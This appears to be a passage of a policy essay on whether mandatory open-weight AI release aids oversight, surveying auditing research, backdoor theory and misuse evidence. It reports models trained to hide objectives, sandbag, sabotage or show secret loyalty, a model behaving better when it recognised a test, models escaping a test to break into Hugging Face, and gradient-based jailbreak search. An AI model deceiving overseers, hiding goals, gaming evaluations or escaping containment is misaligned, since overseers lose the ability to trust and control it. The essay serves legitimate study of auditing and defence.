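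The review has limits of its own. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and they changed none of their conclusions. (Anthropic has since given METR staff much closer access as embedded evaluators.)

Their reasoning matters more than their conclusion, since an assurance of safety that rests mainly on a model's limited capability will not hold as models improve. Better interpretability or better safeguards would then have to replace it, perhaps soon. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

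## Whether open release makes oversight better

METR could review only what Anthropic agreed to show it. Supporters of a release mandate want to end that kind of dependence. They reason that publication would let many outsiders examine a model, that some would find faults the developer had missed or hidden, and that somebody would then correct them. Any of these steps could fail. A university might download a model it cannot afford to run, study it for a year without noticing a hidden flaw, or find the flaw but be unable to remove it from the copies already in use.

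### What testers cannot do from outside

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that queries alone are a poor basis for an audit. An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so she has to guess which ones matter. Her tests can prove that a fault exists but not that there is none. She also cannot tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a filter in front of it. A developer that knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw.

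With the weights, she can calculate where to look. Suppose she wants a string of 20 tokens that makes a model ignore its safety training, and the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. There are about two million ways to change one token of her current string. From outside, she would have to try them one at a time. With the weights, she can run the model's calculation backwards once, as training does, to get a rough estimate of the effect of every change, and then test the most promising. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from researchers who developed them on an open model and then tried them on the closed ones. (Attackers can use the same method.)

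White-box access also lets an auditor fine-tune a model to see whether its safety training hid a dangerous ability rather than removing it. If she worries that the model flatters users' political views, she can also check whether its internal activity distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones. Finding no difference would be better evidence against this than a few hundred inoffensive conversations, though she might have used the wrong probe.

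Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, meaning the training data, code, documentation and results of the company's own tests. These help auditors choose tests and trace problems to their source. An open-weight release doesn't have to include any of them.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box tests are the necessary minimum for an audit, noting that they are easy to repeat, work on any architecture and examine the system itself. The last point is fair, because someone who studied only Grok's weights would have missed the system prompt that preceded its "MechaHitler" replies. But the paper goes too far when it says that black-box results are guaranteed to match how a system behaves in practice, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved better when it recognised a test.

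Casper and colleagues propose that auditors work through a controlled connection or on the developer's premises. Neither requires publishing the model, so a reader could accept their whole argument and still oppose a release mandate.

### Who could study a frontier model

Kimi K3 is a 1.56-terabyte download, so an outsider needs at least 20 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to load it. If each chip rents for \$3 an hour, a week's work costs about \$10,000, which many university groups could pay. Full fine-tuning costs far more, because the software has to store several extra numbers for every weight. A common rule of thumb is 16 bytes per weight, so the 2.8 trillion weights of K3.1 Pro would take about 45 terabytes, or 560 chips costing \$1,680 an hour in total. Methods such as LoRA need much less memory.

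Paris and Rismani (2025), in *When Openness Fails*, use the cost of fine-tuning to criticise definitions of openness based on licences and published components. They draw on system safety, a branch of engineering that explains accidents by how people, machines and institutions interact, not only by broken parts. In their invented example, an organisation publishes the weights, code and data of a model for a minority dialect under a permissive licence. The dialect's speakers may still lack computers or expertise, not know they are allowed to change the model, or depend on the organisation to maintain it. Paris and Rismani would therefore judge a release by who can use it, for what purpose, and whether it has a working channel for reporting errors.

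Their criticism is strongest when the aim is to give a community control over its own technology. Oversight is less demanding, since a few dozen capable groups independent of the developer might be enough. But a legislature that wanted those groups to inspect frontier models would probably have to fund them, because publishing a model doesn't pay for the work of inspecting it.

The Columbia Convening, a meeting of more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists in November 2024, took a more hopeful view. Its report, *A Different Approach to AI Safety* by François, Péran and colleagues (2025), appeared before Paris and Rismani's paper but responds to part of its argument. The participants also saw safety as a property of the whole system at least as much as of the model. They concluded that an open community could build much of what was missing, including shared tests, filters and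 interpretability tools, so that each group would not have to start from scratch. One example is Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma models. François and colleagues acknowledge large gaps, including too few tests in many languages and weak defences against malicious instructions hidden in the material an AI agent reads. Their claim that openness can improve safety rests on the judgement of experts, several of whom work for organisations that publish models. They did not measure how many faults outsiders had found.

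Safety research depends on open models. Outsiders could not have measured the internal effects of subliminal learning in Qwen without its weights, and many of the auditing experiments below use Llama or Qwen. However, developers published these models voluntarily, and most of them are small. Llama 3.3 70B, among the largest in the experiments, has one-fortieth as many weights as K3.1 Pro. Researchers' dependence on open models is a strong argument against banning them, but a weaker one for forcing companies to publish their best models. To justify a mandate, supporters would need to show that frontier models have faults that researchers cannot study in smaller ones.

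### The hidden-objective experiment

The best-known test of whether auditors can find a hidden fault is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues. One group at Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, even when it knew that users would not want it. (A reward model is a program that stands in for human raters during reinforcement learning.) They planted this objective in three steps:

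1. They had a language model write blog posts, memos and research summaries about an invented Oxford study, which had supposedly found 52 errors in reward models. According to these documents, reward models favour recipes that contain chocolate and penalise advice to see a doctor. They then trained Claude on the documents.
2. They trained it to exploit 47 of the 52 errors, first with examples and then with rewards.
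3. They trained it to keep the objective secret, partly by using prompts designed to make it confess.

The model also began to exploit the five errors it had never been rewarded for exploiting. When a news article in its prompt described another error, the model sometimes exploited that one too, while answering a question about a different article. It had apparently learned a general objective in addition to the 47 specific behaviors it was rewarded for.

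Four teams who knew nothing about the training then investigated the model to find the cause of its odd behaviour, such as ending poems with verses about the poem itself. Three teams had the weights and a large sample of the training data, though one agreed not to use sparse autoencoders. The fourth team, made up of researchers from outside Anthropic, could only query the model.

| Team | Access | Route to the answer | Hours | Researcher-hours |
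|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and data | An internal feature led to the invented documents | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and data | A list of odd behaviours, then hints from the model and its features | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data, no sparse autoencoders | Hints from the model, then a search of the data | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Queries only | None found | Over 14 | Over 70 |

Team 3 used the weights only to run the model. They wrote the opening of the model's reply as if it were a private note about what the model should not mention, then let the model continue. Some of the hundreds of continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study. The team was about to search the data for those terms when a search for an invented person's name found the documents.

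Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours. They noticed that the model rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy on average, but they could not rule out the simpler explanation that someone had trained each odd habit into it directly. Seeing the training data would have helped them rule this out.

All three successful teams found the answer in the training data, where about one sequence in 10,000 came from the invented documents. Marks and colleagues later found that an ordinary search tool, which did not use the audited model, could have located these documents. When they searched for a sentence that Team 1 had used, about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors", one of the documents was the twentieth closest match. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise attributes the teams' success largely to their access to the data.

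No team had the weights without the data, so the experiment did not test the access that a mandate limited to weights would provide.

The table also oversimplifies the comparison. The invented documents stated the cause outright, whereas a real fault might come from thousands of passages that each look harmless. The teams differed in size and experience, and four teams are too few for firm conclusions. Marks and colleagues believe Team 4 could in principle have succeeded with queries alone, because the model would describe the invented study in detail to anyone who knew to ask about it.

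### Audits since then

Later work on the same kind of model shows that access to a model's weights can help an auditor even without the training data. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes an AI auditor equipped with a tool that turns a model's activations into text. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, and the tool's output described this as a case of known biases in reward models. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (Dubach, 2026) reports that the auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts without training data, four to five times as often as with other tools. An outsider would need the weights to do this, because the tool starts as a copy of the model it examines.

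When the auditor had the pretraining data, plain search worked well and the tool added nothing. The auditor did worse when it also had the post-training data, because it expected to find the problem there and searched in the wrong place. An outside group given a full release could make the same mistake.

Two projects published models for others to practise auditing. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the reward-seeking model using Llama 3.3 70B. After they trained it to hide its objective, black-box methods almost never got it to reveal that objective. One feature in a public sparse autoencoder was active when the model exploited the invented errors, but the researchers do not know whether an auditor would have understood what the feature meant.

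The other project gives less support to white-box methods. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) had an AI agent investigate 56 models built with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. The agent identified the behaviour about 37% of the time through ordinary conversation. The best tools, which used a second model to write varied prompts, raised this above 50% without access to the weights. Tools that read internal activity helped mainly with easier targets, though there were exceptions. One such tool raised the success rate from 0% to 88% on a group of models that argued against AI regulation. The agent often used good tools too little or misread their results, so these figures partly reflect its own limitations, but they still show that deeper access does not automatically improve an audit.

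Some audits depend on being able to train the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* describes a contest to detect sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does badly on a test. Black-box methods mostly failed. Probes worked fairly well until the opposing team added distracting behaviours that caused false alarms. Fine-tuning on a single correct example from the test restored full performance in every sandbagging model. But it also improved honest models, so an improvement was weaker evidence that a model had been sandbagging.

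Narrow faults are especially hard to find from outside. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, studied small models that secretly favoured one politician in certain circumstances. Black-box audits found nothing unless the auditor already knew which politician, and even then no standard questioning method succeeded in more than 17% of attempts. A monitor that read samples of the training data caught the harmful examples, though less precisely when those examples made up a smaller share of the data.

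More readers could help find faults that a model does not hide. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work without training them to conceal it. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts, but its summaries exposed only one of the three. The auditor had flagged sabotage in individual transcripts from the other two, but its summaries omitted it among thousands of lesser problems. A researcher who read the most suspicious transcripts identified all three within two hours and also cleared the two harmless models in the test. Outsiders could do much of this reading with access to a closed model if they could test it in the settings where it misbehaves.

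### Backdoors that nobody can feasibly find

A dishonest developer might be able to plant a fault that no auditor could find, even with the weights and the data. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays another firm to train a program for approving loans. The firm delivers an accurate program with a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key get an application approved by changing a few insignificant digits in it.

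Call the program from honest training $h$ and the one with the backdoor $\tilde h$. A detector $D$ is any test that runs in a feasible time and gives 1 when it raises an alarm. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every such test,

$$\bigl|\Pr[D(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[D(h)=1]\bigr| \approx 0$$

More exactly, the difference must shrink faster than $1/n^c$ for every constant $c$ as the security setting $n$ (roughly, the length of the key) grows. A test that usually catches the backdoor would then wrongly flag honest programs almost as often.

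If the bank can only send queries, the firm can hide a backdoor in any such classifier with digital signatures, which computers use to prove who sent a message. The program reverses its decision if the least significant digits of the numbers in an application contain a valid signature. Nobody can forge the signature without the key, so nobody else can feasibly find even one application that the honest and dishonest programs would treat differently. Someone who could read the program might still notice the check.

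Goldwasser and colleagues then prove a stronger result for two simple kinds of model, networks with a single hidden layer and models that use a method called random Fourier features. Even with the complete weights and training data, the bank cannot detect the backdoor. The firm uses the bank's data and the prescribed training algorithm, and tampers only with the random numbers that training starts from. Publishing those numbers does not help, because no feasible test can distinguish them from numbers generated honestly.

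The proof for random Fourier features assumes that computers cannot quickly solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The proof for networks assumes the same of the planted clique problem, which is like finding a group of people who all know one another in a large, otherwise random web of acquaintances. Mathematicians have not proved either assumption, and a fast algorithm for either problem could undo the guarantee that depends on it. The white-box proofs also do not cover transformers, and they concern deliberate backdoors, not accidental faults.

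Outside scrutiny can still be useful, but the result means that an inspector who distrusts a developer cannot always rule out wrongdoing by finding nothing wrong with the model. One remedy is for someone else to supply the random numbers and verify the training run, which Goldwasser and colleagues expect to take considerably more computing than the training itself. A law that required developers only to publish the finished model would not make this possible, because the random numbers have to be supplied before training is finished.

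### What public code achieved

The hope that outsiders will find faults comes largely from open-source software and its saying that many eyes make all bugs shallow. Two famous cases show how well this has worked.

In April 2014, engineers at Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon announced that they had independently found a fault, called Heartbleed, in OpenSSL, a free program that encrypted much of the web's traffic. An attacker could send a server a short message, claim that it was much longer and ask for it back. The server did not check the length, so it returned up to 64 kilobytes of its memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys. The faulty code had been public for two years, but OpenSSL had little money and few people whose job was to review it.

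OpenSSL's maintainers released the repair, a few lines that checked the length, the day the fault became public. Large technology companies then began to pay for the upkeep of such programs. But scans by the security researcher Robert Graham found about 600,000 vulnerable servers at the time of the announcement, and about 300,000 were still vulnerable two months later because their owners had not installed the update.

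Someone using the name Jia Tan put a backdoor in xz, a compression tool used in most versions of Linux. They contributed useful work for more than two years and became one of the project's maintainers before adding hidden code that could give an attacker control of other people's computers. In March 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer with no role in the project, noticed that logins were taking half a second too long and traced the delay to xz. The first affected version had come out about five weeks earlier and had reached mainly test versions of Linux. The project's openness let a stranger add the backdoor, but it also helped an outsider find it. The discovery took some luck, since a faster backdoor might have escaped notice.

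Freund could trace a symptom to the instructions that caused it. People who study open weights can see the symptom, but there are no written instructions to find. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) gives the example of a model that overuses the word "delve". The habit may come from formal Nigerian English in the training data, but outsiders without the data can only guess. The paper therefore argues that the "many eyes" argument applies only partly to open weights. Outsiders can attack a published model, test it for prejudice and share what they find, but they are much less able to explain a fault or propose a reliable repair.

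### Repairing a published model

Open-source projects accept corrections from outsiders. Intel and AMD, for instance, regularly send changes to Linux so that it works well with their chips, and the maintainers can read each change before accepting it. An outsider could also offer a model's developer a new set of weights, but the developer could not work out the effects of the change by reading it. Nobel and colleagues add that deeper repairs, such as retraining or a new architecture, require the original data.

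Outsiders can still fine-tune a model to correct a fault and publish the result. But the experiments with insecure code showed that such a repair can fail when the prompt changes, so someone would have to test each corrected version again.

Open release makes it harder to get a repair to everyone. A company with a closed model can replace it on its own servers, and all its customers then use the new version. Once people have downloaded the weights, each of them has to hear about the fault, want the correction and install it. Someone who finds the fault useful can keep the old file. Websites can stop offering that file, but they cannot delete copies from other people's computers.

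Modified versions add to the problem because each published derivative of Llama has its own weights, which do not change when Meta corrects the original. Meta could publish the difference between its old and new weights for other people to add to theirs, but the correction may not work if further training has changed how a derivative's weights work together. Every derivative would need new tests, and many have no one maintaining them.

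This also affects how researchers report what they find. Someone who finds a security flaw in a program usually tells its maintainers first, so they can prepare a fix before attackers learn of it. With open weights, the developer can prepare a better version, but announcing the flaw also gives attackers a way to exploit every old copy. A researcher may have to choose between warning users and keeping the method secret.

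One advantage of open release is that a company cannot quietly withdraw an embarrassing model and deny what it did, because other people can run the same file years later and repeat the test. François and colleagues also value open systems for protecting developers from unexpected updates. A hospital that has tested one version of a model may prefer to keep it, despite its faults, until it has tested the next.

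### Whether the company serves the model it published

A company could publish one set of weights and sell access to another under the same name. The attacker who put a backdoor in the xz software did something similar. Part of the code that activated the backdoor was in the release packages but not in the public repository, so people who read only the repository could not see that part.

Researchers can check whether the company's service matches the published model by sending the same prompts to the service and to their own copy. Because a model's replies are partly random, the researchers have to compare how often different replies occur. A small discrepancy proves little, since even an honest company may round the weights to save memory or add a system prompt and filters.

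Rare differences are even harder to detect. If the two models disagree on one prompt in a million, a tester needs to try about three million random prompts for a 95% chance of finding a disagreement. Random testing could be unable to find a deliberate difference. A company could put software in front of a published model that sends only prompts with a secret signature to a different model. This is similar to the signature check in the loan example, except that the check there was inside the program itself.

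The cryptographic method that Kroll and colleagues described for the visa lottery could in theory prove that each answer came from the published weights. But for a large language model, producing such a proof takes far more computing than producing the answer. An inspector could more simply compare the published file with the one on the company's servers, but she would have to get into the data centre.

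## How open release changes misuse

Open release would let a criminal who wants to misuse a model download the same file as a university that wants to inspect it. How much harm the criminal can do depends partly on which protections still work after the download.

### Safeguards before and after release

A developer that runs its own model can screen requests and answers with filters, watch for patterns of abuse, ban accounts, and withdraw the model if it turns out to be dangerous. These safeguards work only if people use the model through the developer's servers. Training builds other safeguards into the weights.

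| Safeguard | Where it works | Once anyone can download the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on requests and answers | Software around the model | Users can run the model without them |
| Monitoring | The developer's servers | The developer cannot see what people do with their copies |
| Bans and identity checks | The developer's service | People need no account |
| Withdrawal | The developer's service | Existing copies keep working |
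| Trained refusals | The weights | They come with the file, but fine-tuning can remove them |
| Gaps in the model's knowledge | The weights | They are harder to undo, but users can supply some of the missing facts |

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests open and closed models for dangerous abilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the first four losses as permanent and notes that people with the weights can often reverse refusal training easily. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) warns that well-meaning users may also accidentally weaken refusals while fine-tuning a model for something else, and that standard tests often miss the change.

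Some developers build few safeguards into the weights in the first place. GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the hacking tasks and risky biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Some supervision remains after a model is published, because the largest open-weight models need racks of expensive chips and many people use them through a hosting company. The host can filter content and ban users, much as a developer would. But a criminal can rent the chips directly or look for a host that doesn't monitor its customers. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects a black market in access to such models, like the existing ones for malware and stolen passwords.

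### Marginal risk, step by step

People also get around the safeguards on closed models, and they could commit fraud and write malware before chatbots existed. The useful measure is therefore marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for assessing marginal risk and reports that, judged against these steps, six of the seven earlier misuse studies it reviews were incomplete.

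Mozilla, for example, develops its Firefox browser in public, so the repair for a security flaw can appear in the public code before the updated browser reaches users. In the meantime, an attacker can study the repair to learn what was wrong. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, turned such repairs into working attacks on six Firefox releases for about \$1,000 each, and that a victim would only have to click once.

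1. Identify the threat. Criminals who could not write a browser attack themselves might use GLM-5.3 to attack people whose browsers have not yet updated. Firefox has over 200 million users, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.
2. Estimate the risk without open models. Skilled attackers have studied published repairs for years, and an intelligence agency hardly needs a chatbot for it. A closed model might also do the work for someone who got past its safeguards.
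3. List the existing defences. Firefox updates itself and limits what a web page can do to the rest of the computer. Companies that run closed models can ban customers who ask for attacks.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. The price is the best evidence here, since \$1,000 buys very little of a skilled attacker's time. Evidence of actual crime is much thinner. By 6 October 2026, more than a month after Z.ai had published the weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, according to the researcher Nathan Lambert, whom Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, cites.
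5. Consider how easily people could defend themselves. Mozilla could keep a repair private until the update is ready, or ship updates faster. Makers of routers and hospital equipment, whose customers may go years without updating, have no such easy remedy.
6. State the uncertainties. This was a controlled test with one model and one browser. A criminal would also need people to click and some way to profit from it.

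GLM-5.3 probably increases the risk to Firefox users, though Mozilla could remove much of the increase. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues thought that open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, but that judgement is out of date now that there are models like GLM-5.3.

The answer at step 2 depends heavily on what counts as already available. If the comparison includes every open model published so far, each new one may look harmless because it is only a little better than the last. Ten releases, each 5% more capable than the one before, would raise capability by 63% in total, and each could pass the test. A regulator could avoid this by comparing every model with what was available on one fixed date.

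### Models that may be too dangerous to publish

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, accept that openness has served ordinary software well and helped defenders more than attackers. They expect the balance to shift toward attackers for highly capable AI. Attackers can disable a model's safeguards and train it in new abilities, whereas researchers need a lot of time and money to find a flaw, and the fix is often complicated and hard to distribute.

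Seger and colleagues thought that the models of 2023 arguably did not pose the most extreme risks, such as help with new biological weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure. They expected that some later models would, and argued that developers should keep those closed at least until society was better prepared. They also argued that many benefits of openness are available in less risky ways, such as giving researchers and auditors access without publishing the weights.

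This is partly compatible with Kapoor and colleagues' approach, because their six steps are a way to find out whether a given model is one of the dangerous ones. The two positions differ mainly on what to do while the evidence is incomplete. A company can withdraw a closed model if it sees harm after release, but with open weights the first clear evidence of harm may come too late to act on. Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse should not count as evidence of safety. That goes a little too far, because years in which anyone could have misused a model and nobody visibly did are some evidence about that model, though little evidence about a much stronger one.

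If Seger and colleagues are right that even one model is too dangerous to release openly, a mandate without exceptions would still require its release. A developer that decides case by case could withhold that model and publish the others.

In August 2025, OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The larger of the two has about 117 billion weights. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to make the models as dangerous as it could before releasing them. For biology, the researchers used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on security contests in which players break into a system to find hidden text.

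Even after this training, the model did worse in both fields than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of danger. The trained model may have been slightly better at biology than other open-weight models of the time, but it did not go far beyond what open models could already do. OpenAI says the results contributed to its decision to release the model.

This is a much better test than asking an unmodified model to do something dangerous and counting the refusals, because it covers what an attacker could do with the weights. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and its result is a lower bound on what a patient attacker might achieve later with better methods. The result is also more than a year old and doesn't cover models like K3.1 Pro. Under a mandate like Gold's, OpenAI would have had to release gpt-oss whatever the study found. It would also have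 had to release o3, which was more capable than gpt-oss in both fields that worried the company.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, a developer might do better to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. To test this, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch in *Deep Ignorance*, each with 6.9 billion weights. Some learned from ordinary data and others from data that software had filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

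The filtered models knew much less about the biology relevant to such threats, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens of text on the subject, in up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models still substantially resisted this training, whereas safeguards added after pretraining had typically failed within a few dozen steps.

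However, the filtered models could still use the missing information when it appeared in the prompt, and a search tool could put it there. Filtering would therefore be most effective against users who don't know what to look for. The models were also tiny by current standards, and a much larger one might infer some of the missing facts from the remaining training data.

Filtering training data also works better against some dangers than others. A developer can remove papers on particular pathogens and still have a good general assistant. But hacking requires the same understanding of programs as debugging, so a model that knew too little to attack software would also be bad at programming, which is much of what customers pay for. Even in biology, filtering may remove knowledge that a vaccine researcher needs. A company with a closed model could give her a special account, but everyone who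 uses a publicly released model gets the same weights.

A mandate could encourage developers to filter their training data, since a developer that must publish its model has a stronger reason to do so than one that relies on monitoring its own service. But the law would have to give notice well before training, because developers cannot easily remove what a finished model has learned.

### GLM-5.3

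Z.ai knew that GLM-5.3 might be dangerous, so when it announced the model in August 2026, it held back the weights for two weeks of safety work with selected security partners. It conceded that it could not control what people did with the weights after release (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026).

A month later, Anthropic published its own tests in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April as the first model that could build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish. According to Blanco, GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against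 Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues conclude that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious hackers can do, but add that defenders can benefit too.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this conclusion, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had also found GLM-5.3 unusually capable for an open-weight model. The safeguard scores matter less than they appear to, because even if GLM-5.3 had refused every forbidden request in the tests, fine-tuning could have removed the refusals. A low score mainly shows that an attacker doesn't need to fine-tune the model first.

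Other results suggest a narrower danger. By Z.ai's own figures, reported by Baptista and Chen, GLM-5.3 finds flaws about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5 (84.5% against 83.8% on a test called CyberGym) but is much worse at turning them into attacks (54.4% against 78.0% on ExploitBench). In six hours it completed 130 attack-building tasks, while Mythos 5 completed 247. Not every strong open-weight model has these abilities. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* mentions a test of 41 attack tasks in which Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the top closed models succeeded on an average of 20.

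Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) had already reported that hackers were interested in GLM-5.2. In October, a wave of serious flaws came to light in widely used software, including GitLab, where programmers store and share code. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, sees this as the moment when AI's risks to computer security began to materialise. It isn't clear how much open-weight models contributed. Disclosed flaws can be repaired, and Lambert reads the strain on emergency security teams partly as a sign that the system is working.

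Better evidence may be slow to arrive. A company's logs may record a criminal's use of its closed model, but nobody has a log of how he uses a downloaded one, so investigators may never learn which model he used or whether he used one at all. The lack of attacks publicly linked to GLM-5.3 is therefore only mildly reassuring.

### Harm from open image models

The best-documented harm from open release involves AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights became public in August 2022, can run on a home computer. For its 2023 report *How AI is being used to create child sexual abuse imagery*, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such material, examined one dark-web forum where users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in one month. Analysts assessed the 11,108 most likely to be illegal and judged 2,978 of them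 criminal under UK law. The charity warned that offenders could download everything they needed and then work offline, where nobody could detect them.

Adults are targets as well. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted nearly 35,000 downloadable variants of image models, each fine-tuned to depict a particular real person. Of these, 96% depicted women, and many were meant for making sexual images without the person's consent. Users had downloaded the variants almost 15 million times.

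The marginal risk of open models is easier to see with fake intimate images than with hacking. The leading closed image services mostly block requests for such images and can ban users who ask for them. Offenders could already fake pictures with photo-editing software, but each one took skill and time. Kapoor and colleagues, who also considered hacking, judged that open models add considerable risk here and thought defences would be hard to find.

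People misuse closed services too. In early 2026, after users had made large numbers of sexualised pictures of real people with Grok's image tools, xAI was able to restrict the tools because they ran on its own servers. When Runway took down its download page for Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 2024, copies people had already downloaded kept working.

This record shows that people will fine-tune public weights to cause harm and share the results. It is weaker evidence about whether somebody will use a language model to make a biological weapon, because that also requires materials, a laboratory and further skill, which an offender doesn't need to produce an abusive image.

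### What defenders gain

In July 2026, AI models escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading American models, but the models' safeguards interfered, so it used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead. A filter has trouble distinguishing someone who is investigating malicious code from someone who is writing it. A defender with an open-weight model can also keep confidential records on her own computers.

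Open-weight models also find software flaws for people to repair. Z.ai publicly lists 2,436 flaws that its models found in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). Anthropic instead gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model.

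The two totals do not show which approach is better, because they cover different software and were counted differently. Glasswing let defenders start before attackers did, but most defenders could not take part. Saxe complains that attackers now have open agents close to the frontier while the people protecting ordinary companies cannot use the best closed one. The Next Web also reports that Clément Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, thinks openness favours defenders, while Papadatos of SaferAI doubts it.

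Both sides may be right, but about different software. Free access to a model favours defenders where they can install repairs quickly, as with browsers, and attackers where repairs are slow. A hospital's security staff could use GLM-5.3 to find a flaw in an hour, then wait months for the manufacturer to repair the equipment, while an attacker could exploit the flaw the day he found it.

### How far behind open-weight models are

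How long defenders have to prepare depends on how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. Recent estimates of that lag range from about two to seven months.

AISI tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. One network takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as closed models from four months earlier. On the simulated network, it got about as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

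CAISI (2026) rated the same model level with a closed model from February 2026 on hacking, but with one from December 2025 on overall ability. In October the research group Epoch AI used its index of hacking ability to estimate the gap between GLM-5.3 and closed models, which Barry explains in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In May Epoch AI had found an average gap of four months on its general index. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared the newest releases on another general index.

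| Estimate | What the tests covered | Open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | Best available since January | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking; general ability | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months; about 6 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days when the weights came out, 93 days by 3 December |
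| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | Amazon Ergo, the best American one | 175 days when the weights came out, 177 by 3 December |

Much of the spread comes from the tests covering different skills. A model can lag more in one skill than in another, and CAISI's results show that the lag is not always longest in hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of about seven months even for understanding how to assemble IKEA furniture. The estimates also cover different models, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is newer than the two GLM models.

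The measured lag also depends on the day it is measured. Raschka finds that a closed model first reached K3.1 Pro's score 64 days before Moonshot published the weights. Nobody had published better weights by 3 December, so the lag had grown by 29 days, although neither model had changed. Raschka counts only closed models that the public could use, and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

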